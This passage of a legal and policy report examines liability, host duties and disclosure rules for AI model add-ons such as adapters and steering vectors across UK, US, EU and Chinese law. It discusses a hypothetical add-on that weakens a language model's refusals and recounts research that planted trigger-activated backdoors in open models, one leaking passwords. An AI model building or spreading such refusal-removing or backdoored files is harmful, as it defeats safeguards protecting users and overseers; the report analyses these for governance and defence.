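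Even a clear difference between versions may not show that the modification caused the omission in a particular agreement. If the modified model omits the warning 90 times in 1,000 and the original omits it twice, the modification accounts for 88 of the 90 omissions, or about 98%. If the figures were 60 and 40, it would account for only a third. The modification would have increased the risk by half, but a claimant who had to show that it probably caused her injury could not do so with these figures alone. She would need the modified model's rate to be more than double the original's. Statistical significance is a poor substitute for this calculation, because with enough test runs even a tiny difference in failure rates becomes significant.

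The number of versions also doubles with each add-on. Alibaba's image service sometimes ran six adapters at once, which would require 64 versions even if their strengths never varied. Hacker and Holweg suggest new legislation that would let courts presume that the original developer was at fault, or its model defective, unless the developer had deposited a reference copy of the model. The original version of an open-weight model is usually still available, so the missing evidence is more likely to be the hobbyist's deleted file, or a record of which add-ons the firm was running that day and at what strength.

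## Unlawful uses and the duties of hosting platforms

Several recent laws define forbidden tools by their purpose, so they can apply to an add-on whatever its size or training cost. A hobbyist who is outside the EU's product liability rules and far below every compute threshold may still commit a crime in the UK by publishing an adapter for fake nude pictures. These laws suit file C, the adapter that reproduces one person's likeness, because a file's single function is good evidence of its purpose. None of them covers file D, and it would be hard to distinguish criminals from safety researchers under a similar law about D.

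Makers of add-ons are often anonymous, so much of the enforcement falls to hosts. In the EU and the United States, a host must usually remove certain unlawful files once it knows about them, but does not have to search for them. A Chinese court expected more of a platform that promoted its users' adapters and earned money from them.

### Two British offences

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, recorded 426 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2025, up from 199 in 2024, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has since made it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The thing need only help to create the images, and it can be a program, a service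 or "information in electronic form". An adapter made for this purpose clearly qualifies, although it contains no model and cannot run alone. A script for producing the adapter probably qualifies too.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People who possessed or supplied the tool, but not those who made it, have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The offence does not cover a general image model, even if criminals misuse it, because its developer did not make it for that use. Courts will have to infer an adapter's purpose from evidence such as its name, its training images and its maker's messages.

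This offence and a related change were still not in force in the August 2026 text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The change would extend the ban on possessing a "paedophile manual" to guidance on creating the images. This would matter for anything like file F, because possessing instructions could be a crime even if no adapter existed yet.

A second offence, on generators of fake intimate images, has applied since 29 June 2026. It covers making, adapting, supplying and offering a tool, but not possessing one, and the maximum sentence is three years. The purpose test is met if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for such images. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool being used without the depicted person's consent.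 A company that runs a generator on its own servers can check for consent and block requests. Someone who posts an adapter for anyone to download gives up nearly all control over its use, so they would find this defence much harder to prove.

### American laws on voice and likeness

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, treats a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness as property. According to the text in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024), one clause lets people sue anyone who distributes or makes available software or other technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce the likeness, voice or photograph of "a particular, identifiable individual". The distributor is liable only if they know that the person did not authorise this. Just making the tool or keeping a private copy does not create liability under this clause.

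The wording fits a small adapter better than a large commercial product. A voice-cloning service can copy anyone whose recording a customer uploads, so its provider can argue that its purpose is not to copy any particular individual. File C produces the likeness of one identifiable person and has little other use. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that a knowing violation can triple the damages and that unauthorised use of a likeness is also a minor crime in Tennessee.

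A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a similar right nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). It does not appear to have passed either chamber since, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The committee replaced the bill's original text with an amended one. As introduced in May, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would make people liable for distributing a product or service that meets any one of three conditions:

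- its primary design purpose is to produce unauthorised digital replicas of specifically identified people
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from this
- its distributor, or someone working with the distributor, promotes it for this purpose.

The conditions follow the pattern of those in a 1998 American law against tools for breaking copy protection. Ordinary distributors would be liable only if they knew what the product was or deliberately avoided finding out. Like the ELVIS Act, the bill does not cover possession or private use.

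### The EU ban of December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, both of which apply to AI systems rather than files. They ban systems that generate or manipulate intimate material about people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026 and cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The prohibition on intimate material concerns realistic depictions of identifiable people (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), including video and audio (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

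According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a provider can break the ban if its system is intended to produce the material, as with a "nudifier" app, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban just by giving its system an innocent description. But Cuatrecasas points out that editing a picture does not count as manipulation if it exposes no more of a person's intimate parts and does not alter the nature of any sexual activity shown.

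File C alone is not an AI system, so the ban probably does not cover a person who only uploads it. A website that runs C for its visitors provides a system, and an adapter that draws the same face every time makes the result easy to foresee and reproduce, so the site would have to block intimate images. Someone who uses C at home is probably outside the ban, because the AI Act's duties for users do not apply to purely personal use. That case is left to national criminal law, and a 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing such images by June 2027.

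The table compares the five rules.

| Law | Object | State of mind | Acts covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, child sexual abuse image generators | Anything made or adapted to create such images or help create them, including electronic information | Purpose; suppliers and possessors can prove that they had no cause to suspect it | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Enacted; not in force as of August |
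| UK, intimate image generators | Anything for creating fake intimate images of a person, or helping to create them | Purpose, as a reasonable person would see it | Making, adapting, supplying | In force |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Technology whose primary purpose or function is one identifiable person's voice or likeness | Knowledge that the person did not authorise it | Distributing, making available | In force |
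| NO FAKES Act, as introduced | Products designed for, promoted for or hardly useful except for replicas of identified people | Knowledge or deliberate avoidance of it; for many hosts, a notice | Distributing, importing, making available | Bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | AI systems that generate intimate material without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None specified; intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards | Placing on the market, putting into service, using | In force since 2 December |

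### The Ultraman case

The most detailed court decisions about sharing adapters come from China and concern Ultraman, a Japanese science-fiction hero. In February 2024 Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development, which holds copyright in the character, sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, which runs an image-generation platform. The published commentary left out the parties' names, which appear in CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*.

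Users of the platform could upload pictures of Ultraman, choose a base model, adjust some settings, and train and publish a LoRA adapter. Other users loaded the adapter, typed a prompt and received pictures that closely resembled the character. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), the company showed Ultraman pictures and adapters on its homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

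The company argued that it only supplied neutral technology and that its users had chosen all the training pictures. It relied on China's safe harbour, which protects platforms that remove infringing material after a notice. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted that the company had not infringed the copyright directly and had no general duty to check every upload in advance. But the court held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement, because it should have known about the infringement and had not taken reasonable precautions.

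The court inferred this knowledge from the circumstances. Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the homepage and on the adapters' covers. The adapters also made the infringement more predictable. An Ultraman adapter reproduces the character's features every time, whereas a base model's response to a prompt varies, so a platform can rarely know what its users will get from it. The court reasoned that this predictability made the platform better able to recognise and prevent the infringement. Because any user could load a published adapter repeatedly, the company should also have foreseen that the infringement would spread.

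The company sold memberships and rewarded users for publishing adapters, so the court found that it benefited directly and had a higher duty of care. The court also reasoned that, unlike the developers of the open-source base models, who supplied a general technology, the company had adapted that technology for paying customers and should have understood how those customers used it.

The company's precautions were poor. It stated in its user agreement that it would not review uploads, and the evidence did not clearly show that it gave users a prominent way to complain, according to Hogan Lovells. After the lawsuit began, the company blocked the material and started checking for infringement. The court treated these steps as proof that the company could have taken them earlier.

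The court ordered the company to delete the infringing pictures and adapters, stop offering those adapters and take measures to prevent further infringement (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). The company also had to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what the claimant had sought. The court refused to order the removal of everything related to Ultraman, because users may lawfully use the character for study, research or personal enjoyment, according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*. The claimant appealed, arguing that the company had also competed unfairly. In December 2024 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected that argument and upheld the judgment.

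The reasoning about predictability matters for other add-ons. An adapter's narrow effect is a reason not to regulate it under the EU's rules on new models, but in the Hangzhou case it was a reason to expect more of the platform. The Hangzhou approach seems right for likeness adapters, since a host can learn what file C does from one sample picture.

A platform's legal position can also be worse when no user-made adapter is involved. In an earlier Ultraman case, a platform generated the character when users typed its name. The Guangzhou Internet Court held in February 2024 that the platform had itself infringed the copyright, and awarded 10,000 yuan.

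A Shanghai court reached a different result in November 2025, holding a user liable but not the platform. The user, Li, had trained and published an adapter for Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. According to the summary of *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the court held Li directly liable for copying the character while gathering the training images and while training, publishing and using the adapter. Li had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), but the platform owed nothing. The platform had complaint channels and a review process for uploads, and it removed all the Medusa adapters and updated its keyword filter as soon as it received the lawsuit.

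Both platforms acted after being sued, so speed alone does not explain the results. The Shanghai platform already had a working system for complaints and reviews, whereas the Hangzhou platform had told its users it would not review anything. A host that wants to avoid liability in China should therefore set up its procedures before the first complaint and think carefully before promoting adapters of famous characters.

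### Hosts in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates hosts, but other laws determine what is illegal. The Act defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, in itself or in relation to an activity. An adapter is information, so a host may have to treat it as illegal content if national law forbids supplying it.

A host is not liable for a user's file if it does not know that the file is illegal, but it must act quickly once it knows. Governments may not require it to monitor everything its users upload. Every host, however small, must provide an electronic way to report illegal content. A report should give the exact location of the content and explain why it is illegal. The report counts as giving the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that removes a file must normally tell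 the uploader why. Larger platforms must also handle appeals, give priority to reports from officially recognised organisations and suspend users who often post obviously illegal material.

Suppose a woman reports file C, which reproduces her face. If the page gives her name and shows fake nude pictures, the host can see the problem immediately. If it shows ordinary portraits under an invented name, the host has to decide whether they depict her and whether national law on privacy or likeness forbids the file. Many hosts would remove the file anyway, because keeping it brings them little benefit and some risk, and they could remove a satirist's adapter for the same reason.

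Data protection law may require more. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), a case about a fake advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of the advertising site had to identify advertisements with sensitive personal data before publishing them and check who had placed them. The operator could not rely on the exemption for hosts. An adapter page with someone's name and intimate pictures closely resembles that advertisement. It is less clear whether the adapter's numbers are themselves personal data, and no court appears to have decided this.

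The British offences on image generators have their own exemption for hosts, which covers storing a user's file if the host did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it after finding out. Another provision, also not in force in August 2026, would allow up to ten years in prison for someone who runs or moderates an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse.

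### Hosts in the United States

Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), American courts may not treat a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This blocks most claims against a hub over a user's upload, even if someone has complained to the hub about it. It does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act creates a property right in a person's likeness, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers state laws. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal law. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit allowed a newsreader's claim under Pennsylvania law over the use of her photograph. Neither decision binds the federal courts in Tennessee. The NO FAKES Act would largely avoid this dispute by creating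 a federal right.

Under the separate rules for copyright, a host that removes infringing material after a proper notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers is generally not liable for damages. An American owner of a character like Ultraman could easily have sample pictures removed this way, but would find it harder to show that the adapter itself is an infringing copy, for the reasons given in the discussion of licences.

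Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required many platforms to remove an intimate picture, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The duty covers pictures and videos, so a host could comply by deleting the samples on file C's page while leaving the adapter available.

The NO FAKES Act as introduced would close part of this gap, because a person could send a notice about a tool as well as a picture. Platforms could face damages of up to $750,000 per work, according to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026). When users upload reported material again, certain platforms would have to use a digital fingerprint to find and remove matching copies of a replica, but for a tool they would only have to remove the file in the notice. Requiring platforms to find copies of adapters too would help little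 if the fingerprint were an ordinary hash, which changes when anyone alters a single number in the file. Comparing what the adapters produce would work better, though it would cost more.

All these protections are weaker for a site that also runs the adapters. The site supplies the base model, the computing power and the finished picture, so it can't easily argue that all the content came from the user. American courts have not settled how section 230 applies to such pictures, but in the EU the new ban applies to the site even if a user supplied the adapter.

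### The rules of Hugging Face and Civitai

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits unlawful material, sexual content involving minors, and sexual content used for harassment or published without the explicit consent of the people it depicts. Users can report a repository, and the company can restrict or remove it. Makers can also require people to request access before downloading a file. The policy has no general ban on models with weakened refusals, and the site hosts many of them. File C would clearly break the rules if its page showed sexual pictures, but it is less clear how the policy applies to a non-sexual likeness adapter. File D could remain unless Hugging Face considered it unlawful or harmful for some other reason.

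Civitai used to allow models of real people while prohibiting sexual pictures of them. The rule was hard to enforce because someone could download a permitted adapter and make forbidden pictures on their own computer. In May 2025, the company that processed Civitai's card payments withdrew because of the explicit material on the site. Within days, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and pictures of real people, saying it had to do this to continue talks with other payment companies. It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act.

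Payment companies thus brought about the ban in a week, after years of criticism had failed to do so. But they are not accountable to the people depicted or to the makers of lawful adapters, and they gave nobody a chance to make a case. The ban also covered depictions of people who had consented, and of politicians whom someone might want to satirise. A legislature could have written a narrower rule, but none had done so in time.

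In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had earlier been on Civitai. Users had organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them again under uninformative names, and a separate website helped people find them. In January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* found that old requests for deepfakes, and some of the files users had made in response, were still available on Civitai.

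The 5,000 models are about a seventh of the "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. This comparison is rough, because nobody has matched the two sets and other copies may be circulating privately. The ban probably reduced casual use, because people could previously type a celebrity's name into Civitai's search box and now have to know about the Discord group or the index. It was much less of an obstacle to someone determined to find a particular file.

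The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* in 2024. The guidance treats hosts as a separate group between developers and users, with a role in preventing, detecting and responding to misuse. For example, hosts can set rules for uploads and remove models that break them. The guidance is voluntary and provides no test for whether an add-on's purpose is harmful. The movement of files from Civitai to Hugging Face also shows the limits of each host setting its own policy. Hosts could share records of the files they remove, and labels that identify a file's base model would make copies easier to trace.

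### Consent and satire in file C

A few test pictures will show whose face File C produces, but not whether that person consented. An actor might commission an identical adapter for her own film, and nothing in its numbers would show that she had agreed. The ELVIS Act deals with this by requiring knowledge that the use was unauthorized. C's maker never asked for permission and so cannot plausibly claim to have believed there was any, but a stranger who reposts the file might be able to.

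Consent to one use also does not cover all others. The NO FAKES Act as introduced would require a living adult's licence to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. An adapter keeps working after its licence expires, and it works equally well for scenes the actor would have refused. She would be safer if the film company kept the file on its own machines.

The British offence on intimate images may not cover C, because most scenes that C can produce are not intimate. A reasonable person would look at the sample pictures, tags and description, so the offence would cover a maker who advertised nude pictures but might not cover one who posted only portraits. A user could also load C with an adapter that adds nudity but depicts nobody in particular. Each maker could then claim a harmless purpose, and only the user or the service that ran both files would clearly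 have an unlawful one.

Satire raises a different problem, because whether something is satire depends on the picture, not the adapter used to make it. A cartoonist might train an adapter on photographs of a president and share it with other cartoonists, who use it to make hundreds of pictures, some satirical and some just misleading. The ELVIS Act protects comment, satire and parody to the extent that the US Constitution does, but this protection refers to using a likeness, not to distributing a tool. Radio Ink reports that three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns about the NO FAKES Act, and that Senator Ted Cruz mentioned political satire.

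The bill's definition of a forbidden tool can be read in two ways. It concerns replicas made without the authorisation of the person, the holder of the rights "or the law". If the lack of any one of these is enough, the cartoonist is liable because the president did not consent. If all three must be missing, the cartoonist can argue that the law permits satire. The second reading is better, because the first would make it unlawful to distribute a tool for making lawful pictures. The bill's exceptions for satire and news do not apply to sexually explicit pictures, so the cartoonist's argument does not cover the most harmful uses.

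### Safety research and file D

None of the five rules applies to file D, which changes a language model's refusals and doesn't generate images of anyone's face. A legislator could write a new rule against distributing any add-on whose primary purpose is to weaken an AI model's safeguards. That rule would clearly cover D, but it would also cover the modified models that OpenAI built to estimate the worst-case risk of gpt-oss, if the company had shared them with outside testers. The EU's Code of Practice calls for this kind of access.

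The rule could instead require a harmful final purpose, such as fraud or building weapons. D's maker could then say, perhaps truthfully, that people use it to write violent fiction, analyse malicious software or study how models fail. The file would contain the same numbers whatever its purpose, so only the maker's words and conduct could show a criminal one, and a cautious maker would write nothing incriminating.

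Britain has faced this difficulty with hacking tools. Its Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data intending that it be used for hacking, or believing that it is likely to be. Security professionals need many of the same tools as criminals, so prosecutors consider, among other things, whether the tool was developed primarily for crime and whether it has a substantial lawful market. This approach can work for a file sold on a criminal forum. It works less well for an add-on shared on a public hub, because the maker can expect both lawful and criminal users and knows none of them.

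A law can also exempt approved researchers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology acknowledged in 2025 that criminal liability was preventing developers from testing whether their models could produce child sexual abuse images. It proposed to let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection charities to run such tests. The NO FAKES Act has an exemption for research institutions, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. Requiring approval is reasonable for child abuse material, which very few people have a good reason to produce. Requiring it for weakened language models would exclude many students and independent researchers, who have done useful work with such models.

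### Why purpose is clearer in image adapters

A likeness adapter has a narrow effect that a host can see in its output. Its victim is identifiable and can say whether she consented and report the file herself. Few lawful users need a particular private person's face, so a ban restricts little lawful use. When an adapter makes sexual pictures of real people, the harm is so closely tied to its function that a court rarely needs to consider the file's other possible uses.

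A language-model add-on can affect every answer the model gives, and the harm depends on what people later ask, so a few samples cannot show its full effect. Users can also change a steering vector's purpose as well as its strength. File A, for example, makes a model warmer at a positive strength and colder at a negative one. Any eventual victims of file D will probably never have heard of it, so they cannot ask a host to remove it.

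Some language-model add-ons have a clear purpose. If someone trained an adapter to impersonate a particular bank's staff and sold it to fraudsters, a purpose-based offence would suit that adapter as well as it suits C. But such laws cannot deal with accidents. A firm could publish an adapter that causes emergent misalignment while believing it was an ordinary finance assistant.

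## Disclosure and tracing requirements

Disclosure rules might catch honest mistakes that laws about purpose miss. If the firm with the finance assistant had to report how its adapter affected the model's answers to unrelated questions, it would have to run that test and could find the fault before publishing. Users can also learn from disclosures which base model an add-on needs, what data its maker used and whom to contact about a problem. The AI Act's documentation duties almost never apply to makers of add-ons, so a new law or the hosts would have to require disclosure.

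Much of this information disappears when other people reuse a model, and the maker of file D can leave out anything incriminating. The most useful field for add-ons is probably the exact version of the base model. Users need it to run the file, so even D's maker has a reason to state the version.

### How quickly use restrictions disappear

Xu and colleagues checked whether the use restrictions in developers' licences stay visible as other people build on the models. They collected the records of all 2,142,823 openly accessible model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025.

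To build the lineages, the researchers started with the base model that each maker had named in the repository's structured metadata. They then searched the written descriptions for phrases such as "fine-tuned from" and looked for name endings that mark compressed copies. Software matched each name against the full list of repositories, discarded those it could not match and labelled each link as an adapter, a fine-tune, a merge or another type. On 417 test repositories, the method scored 94% for finding the right parents, with both missed and false links lowering the score, and 85% when the link type also had to be correct. A second program searched licence texts for use restrictions and classified 189 of 200 test licences correctly.

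This gave 1,916 original models with visible restrictions and 133,812 descendants within ten steps, where a step is one act of derivation, such as training an adapter. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps:

share ≈ 2^(−h / 1.31)

On this curve, where h is the number of steps from the original model, about 59% of models still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The weights do not include the terms, so a restriction stays visible only if each new maker restates it.

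Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public records whether any restriction applied to a model. They counted a model as undecidable if licence information was missing for it or one of its ancestors, or if it merged parents with conflicting terms and its records did not resolve the conflict. The share of decidable models fell to 38% after one step, rose above half at some of the next three, and dropped to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. The researchers set the limit of auditing at seven steps, where the share falls to 20% or less.

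Although the limit was seven steps, 62% of models were already undecidable after the first, and an ordinary adapter is often only one or two steps from an original model. With a cutoff of 40% instead of 20%, the limit would have been one step.

For comparison, the researchers looked at Python software packages, which list the packages they depend on in machine-readable form. They scored each licence from 0 (permissive) to 1 (requiring derived software to carry the same terms) and followed the chains of packages that depend on strictly licensed ones. The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth. The early loss was about as large as for AI models, but it levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the machine-readable lists. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the Python figures measure how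 strict the licences are, not whether anyone can find them, and packages rarely lack a licence.

These figures describe public metadata and do not measure compliance. A maker may obey a restriction that its metadata omits or ignore one that it lists, and a missing label does not end a legal duty. The audit also covers only one site at one time. It could not trace models whose makers never named a parent model, so the real loss of information is probably greater.

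### Three labelling policies in simulation

Xu and colleagues simulated three policies a host could adopt for models without licence information. Under the first, such a model would inherit the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, it would inherit terms only if its ancestors' terms matched. The third, mandatory declaration, would require every model to have a stated licence, with a restrictive one as the default when there was nothing to inherit. The table shows the average auditing limit, in steps, over 500 runs.

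| Share of unlabelled models the host deals with | Inherit the strictest terms | Inherit only if ancestors agree | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Inheriting labels from ancestor models does little at moderate levels of enforcement because many unlabelled models have no labelled ancestor. Mandatory declaration solves this problem, but at 75% enforcement the result still ranged from 8 steps to over 30, depending on which models the host happened to reach.

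The simulation counts a model as decidable once it has a label, even if the label is wrong. If a hobbyist meant to share file A freely but skipped the licence field, the file could end up with restrictions nobody intended. A host could avoid this by refusing to publish a file until its maker chooses a licence and names a base model. That would take each maker a minute or two and leave fewer missing fields to be filled by default.

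### The proposed Safety Card

A licence label does not describe how a model behaves. Makers usually do that in a model card, the page of text that accompanies a model on a hub. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 75% had fields about safety and only 21% had a policy on acceptable use. More popular models were not better documented.

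Some of the counts probably overstate how much the model cards disclose. The counts come from keyword searches, and the list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes every word that begins with "capabilit". A card that mentions coding capabilities would therefore count as discussing those risks.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard Safety Card with sections on:

- the model's identity and intended uses
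- its base model, and any other models that supplied training data or feedback
- its safety training
- its observed behaviour under realistic misuse
- its known faults and untested areas.

The card applies only to the release it describes. Anyone who modifies the model should update or replace the card, record the change and repeat at least a few key safety tests, even if the change seems minor. For file B, repeating the tests could show whether training on contracts had weakened the model's refusals.

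The template needs some changes for add-ons. Its boxes for the type of model (base, instruction-tuned, chat or agentic) fit neither an adapter nor a steering vector. An adapter's maker could still complete most of the sections on lineage and training, but a steering vector's maker would have nowhere to state the layer or the strength, and test results mean little without them. The template also asks for the most effective way of bypassing the model's safeguards. That answer should go to the original developer, not on a public page.

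Critics of compulsory disclosure argue that long forms are expensive, hide the important facts and often go unread. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, not ordinary consumers. That is much less true of people downloading image adapters at home than of companies choosing a language model. The researchers also accept that makers have reasons to present their work favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosts. For a hobbyist's add-on, a form of seven or eight lines is more realistic than one of several pages.

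### Recording add-ons in six dimensions

Makers also need consistent terms for their modifications. "Fine-tuning" can mean retraining a whole model or making a 40 MB adapter. They could use the taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues, which describes every modification along the same six dimensions. The table applies it to files A and B.

| Dimension | File A: steering vector for tone | File B: adapter for a firm's contracts |
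|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what changes? | Activations | Parameters |
| Goal: why? | Behaviour control, which includes style | Task specialisation |
| Data: what does it need? | A small labelled set | A small labelled set, in the standard entry for adapters |
| Persistence: how long does it last? | Transient, but a stored vector counts as a persistent part of the system | Permanent, whether planned or ad hoc |
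| Scope: how much of the model? | Activations only | Part of the model, as a removable module |
| Model type | Large language model | Large language model |

These entries are short enough for a computer to read and a host to search. A hospital, for instance, could use them to see that a supplier had added a steering vector without changing the weights. Afdideh and colleagues stress that an entry does not determine whether a change has legal consequences.

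The scheme does not record the file's identity, its base model or any test results, so it could supplement a card but not replace one. Its list of goals also omits weakening safeguards, so the closest accurate entry for file D is "behaviour control", the same as for file A.

### What a signature proves

An accurate model card can still be attached to the wrong file, a problem that hashes and signatures address. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so any change to the file changes the hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. To sign a file, the publisher encrypts its hash, or a list of hashes, with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

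Google (2025) supports signing AI models in particular because people cannot read a collection of weights to see whether someone has tampered with it. The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, also recommends signing. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source software security group, has published a common signing format, with contributors from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. As NVIDIA describes it, the signer lists every file in the model with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

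*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 for companies that use open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking where a file came from before testing what it does. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Checking the source first makes sense because fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's protections without affecting its ordinary performance.

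Help Net Security describes two experiments that show what this check can and cannot detect. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Comparing the altered file's hash with the original developer's would immediately show the change. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which then revealed a software project's passwords when the trigger appeared in its input. If ProjectDiscovery had published that model under its own name and signed it, the signature would have been valid.

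A signature therefore shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. It may not reveal the publisher's real identity either, because the common format accepts certificates that people issue to themselves. The maker of file D could sign it under a pseudonym, and users would learn only that the same unknown person had signed D's earlier versions.

A signature on an add-on also covers less than one on a full model, because the base model is not among the signed files. The format allows optional extra information, which makers should use to include the base model's hash. An add-on that fits several releases could list the hash of each one its maker tested. The signature does not record the strength at which a user later runs a steering vector, or which other add-ons the user loads with it, so a company would have to log those itself.

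### Tracing a merged model

Merging breaks this chain. File E has different weights from its base model, so it has a different hash, and the signatures on the base model and on D no longer match anything in it. E's maker can name both sources on the file's page or omit them.

A host can sometimes recover the connection from the weights. If W is a matrix in the suspected base model and W′ the same matrix in E, the host subtracts one from the other:

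W′ − W = sBA

The right-hand side is D's correction. A difference of rank 16 or less is strong evidence of a merged adapter, because a full fine-tune would normally leave a difference of much higher rank. Rounding adds a small error to the result. If the host also has D on file, it can calculate sBA from D and check whether it matches the difference. The host has to guess the right base model, but E must have the same shape as its base, so there are few candidates.

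The method becomes less useful as people make more changes. After a merge of two adapters, the difference is a sum:

W′ − W = s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

If someone adds two adapters together, nobody can work out the originals from the sum alone, because endless other pairs would give the same sum. A host that already has both files can still check that they add up to it, but that check would no longer work after further training or heavy compression. Afdideh and colleagues call models that combine several parents "lineage-opaque", because nobody can attribute their behaviour to any single parent.

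Merging can also obscure the terms of use. Xu and colleagues looked at 3,304 merged models with at least one parent that restricted certain uses. When the parents' terms conflicted, 6.6% of the merged models carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. The difference is small and may be partly due to the models' ages.

### An example disclosure for file B

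The form below has the most important fields for an add-on. The firm keeps file B private, so it would hold this record for its own staff, its insurers and any contractor who later works on the system. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Contract-drafting adapter, version 1.2; LoRA, rank 16, 42 MB; SHA-256 hash attached |
| Base model | The 70-billion-parameter model, instruction-tuned release 1.0; hash attached; not tested with other releases |
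| Data | 2,400 of the firm's contracts from 2015 to 2025, about 10 million tokens; client names removed; confidential |
| Purpose | First drafts of contracts in the house style, for a member of staff to check; not for legal advice or decisions about people |
| Tests | 1,000 rental agreements: safety warning missing from 4, compared with 2 without the adapter. 300 harmful requests: 281 refused, compared with 294 without it |
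| Known side effects | Refuses slightly fewer harmful requests; not tested with other add-ons |
| Licence | Internal use only; the base model's licence also applies |
| Contact | The firm's head of IT; last updated 1 December 2026 |

The comparisons with the base model are the most valuable part. A reader told only that the modified model refuses 281 of 300 harmful requests would not know that the original refused 294. In the gas-heater example, the firm would have learned from the line about other add-ons that nobody had tested A and B together.

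The tests are the only field that requires much work, because the firm already has the other information. Shared tests would reduce that work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that on 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for measuring and reducing the risks of AI models, on GitHub. Hugging Face, the largest host of add-ons, contributed to it, and NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face. NVIDIA already publishes suitable tests and recommends signatures, so the purchase would put it in a good position to require both.

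### What file D's maker would disclose

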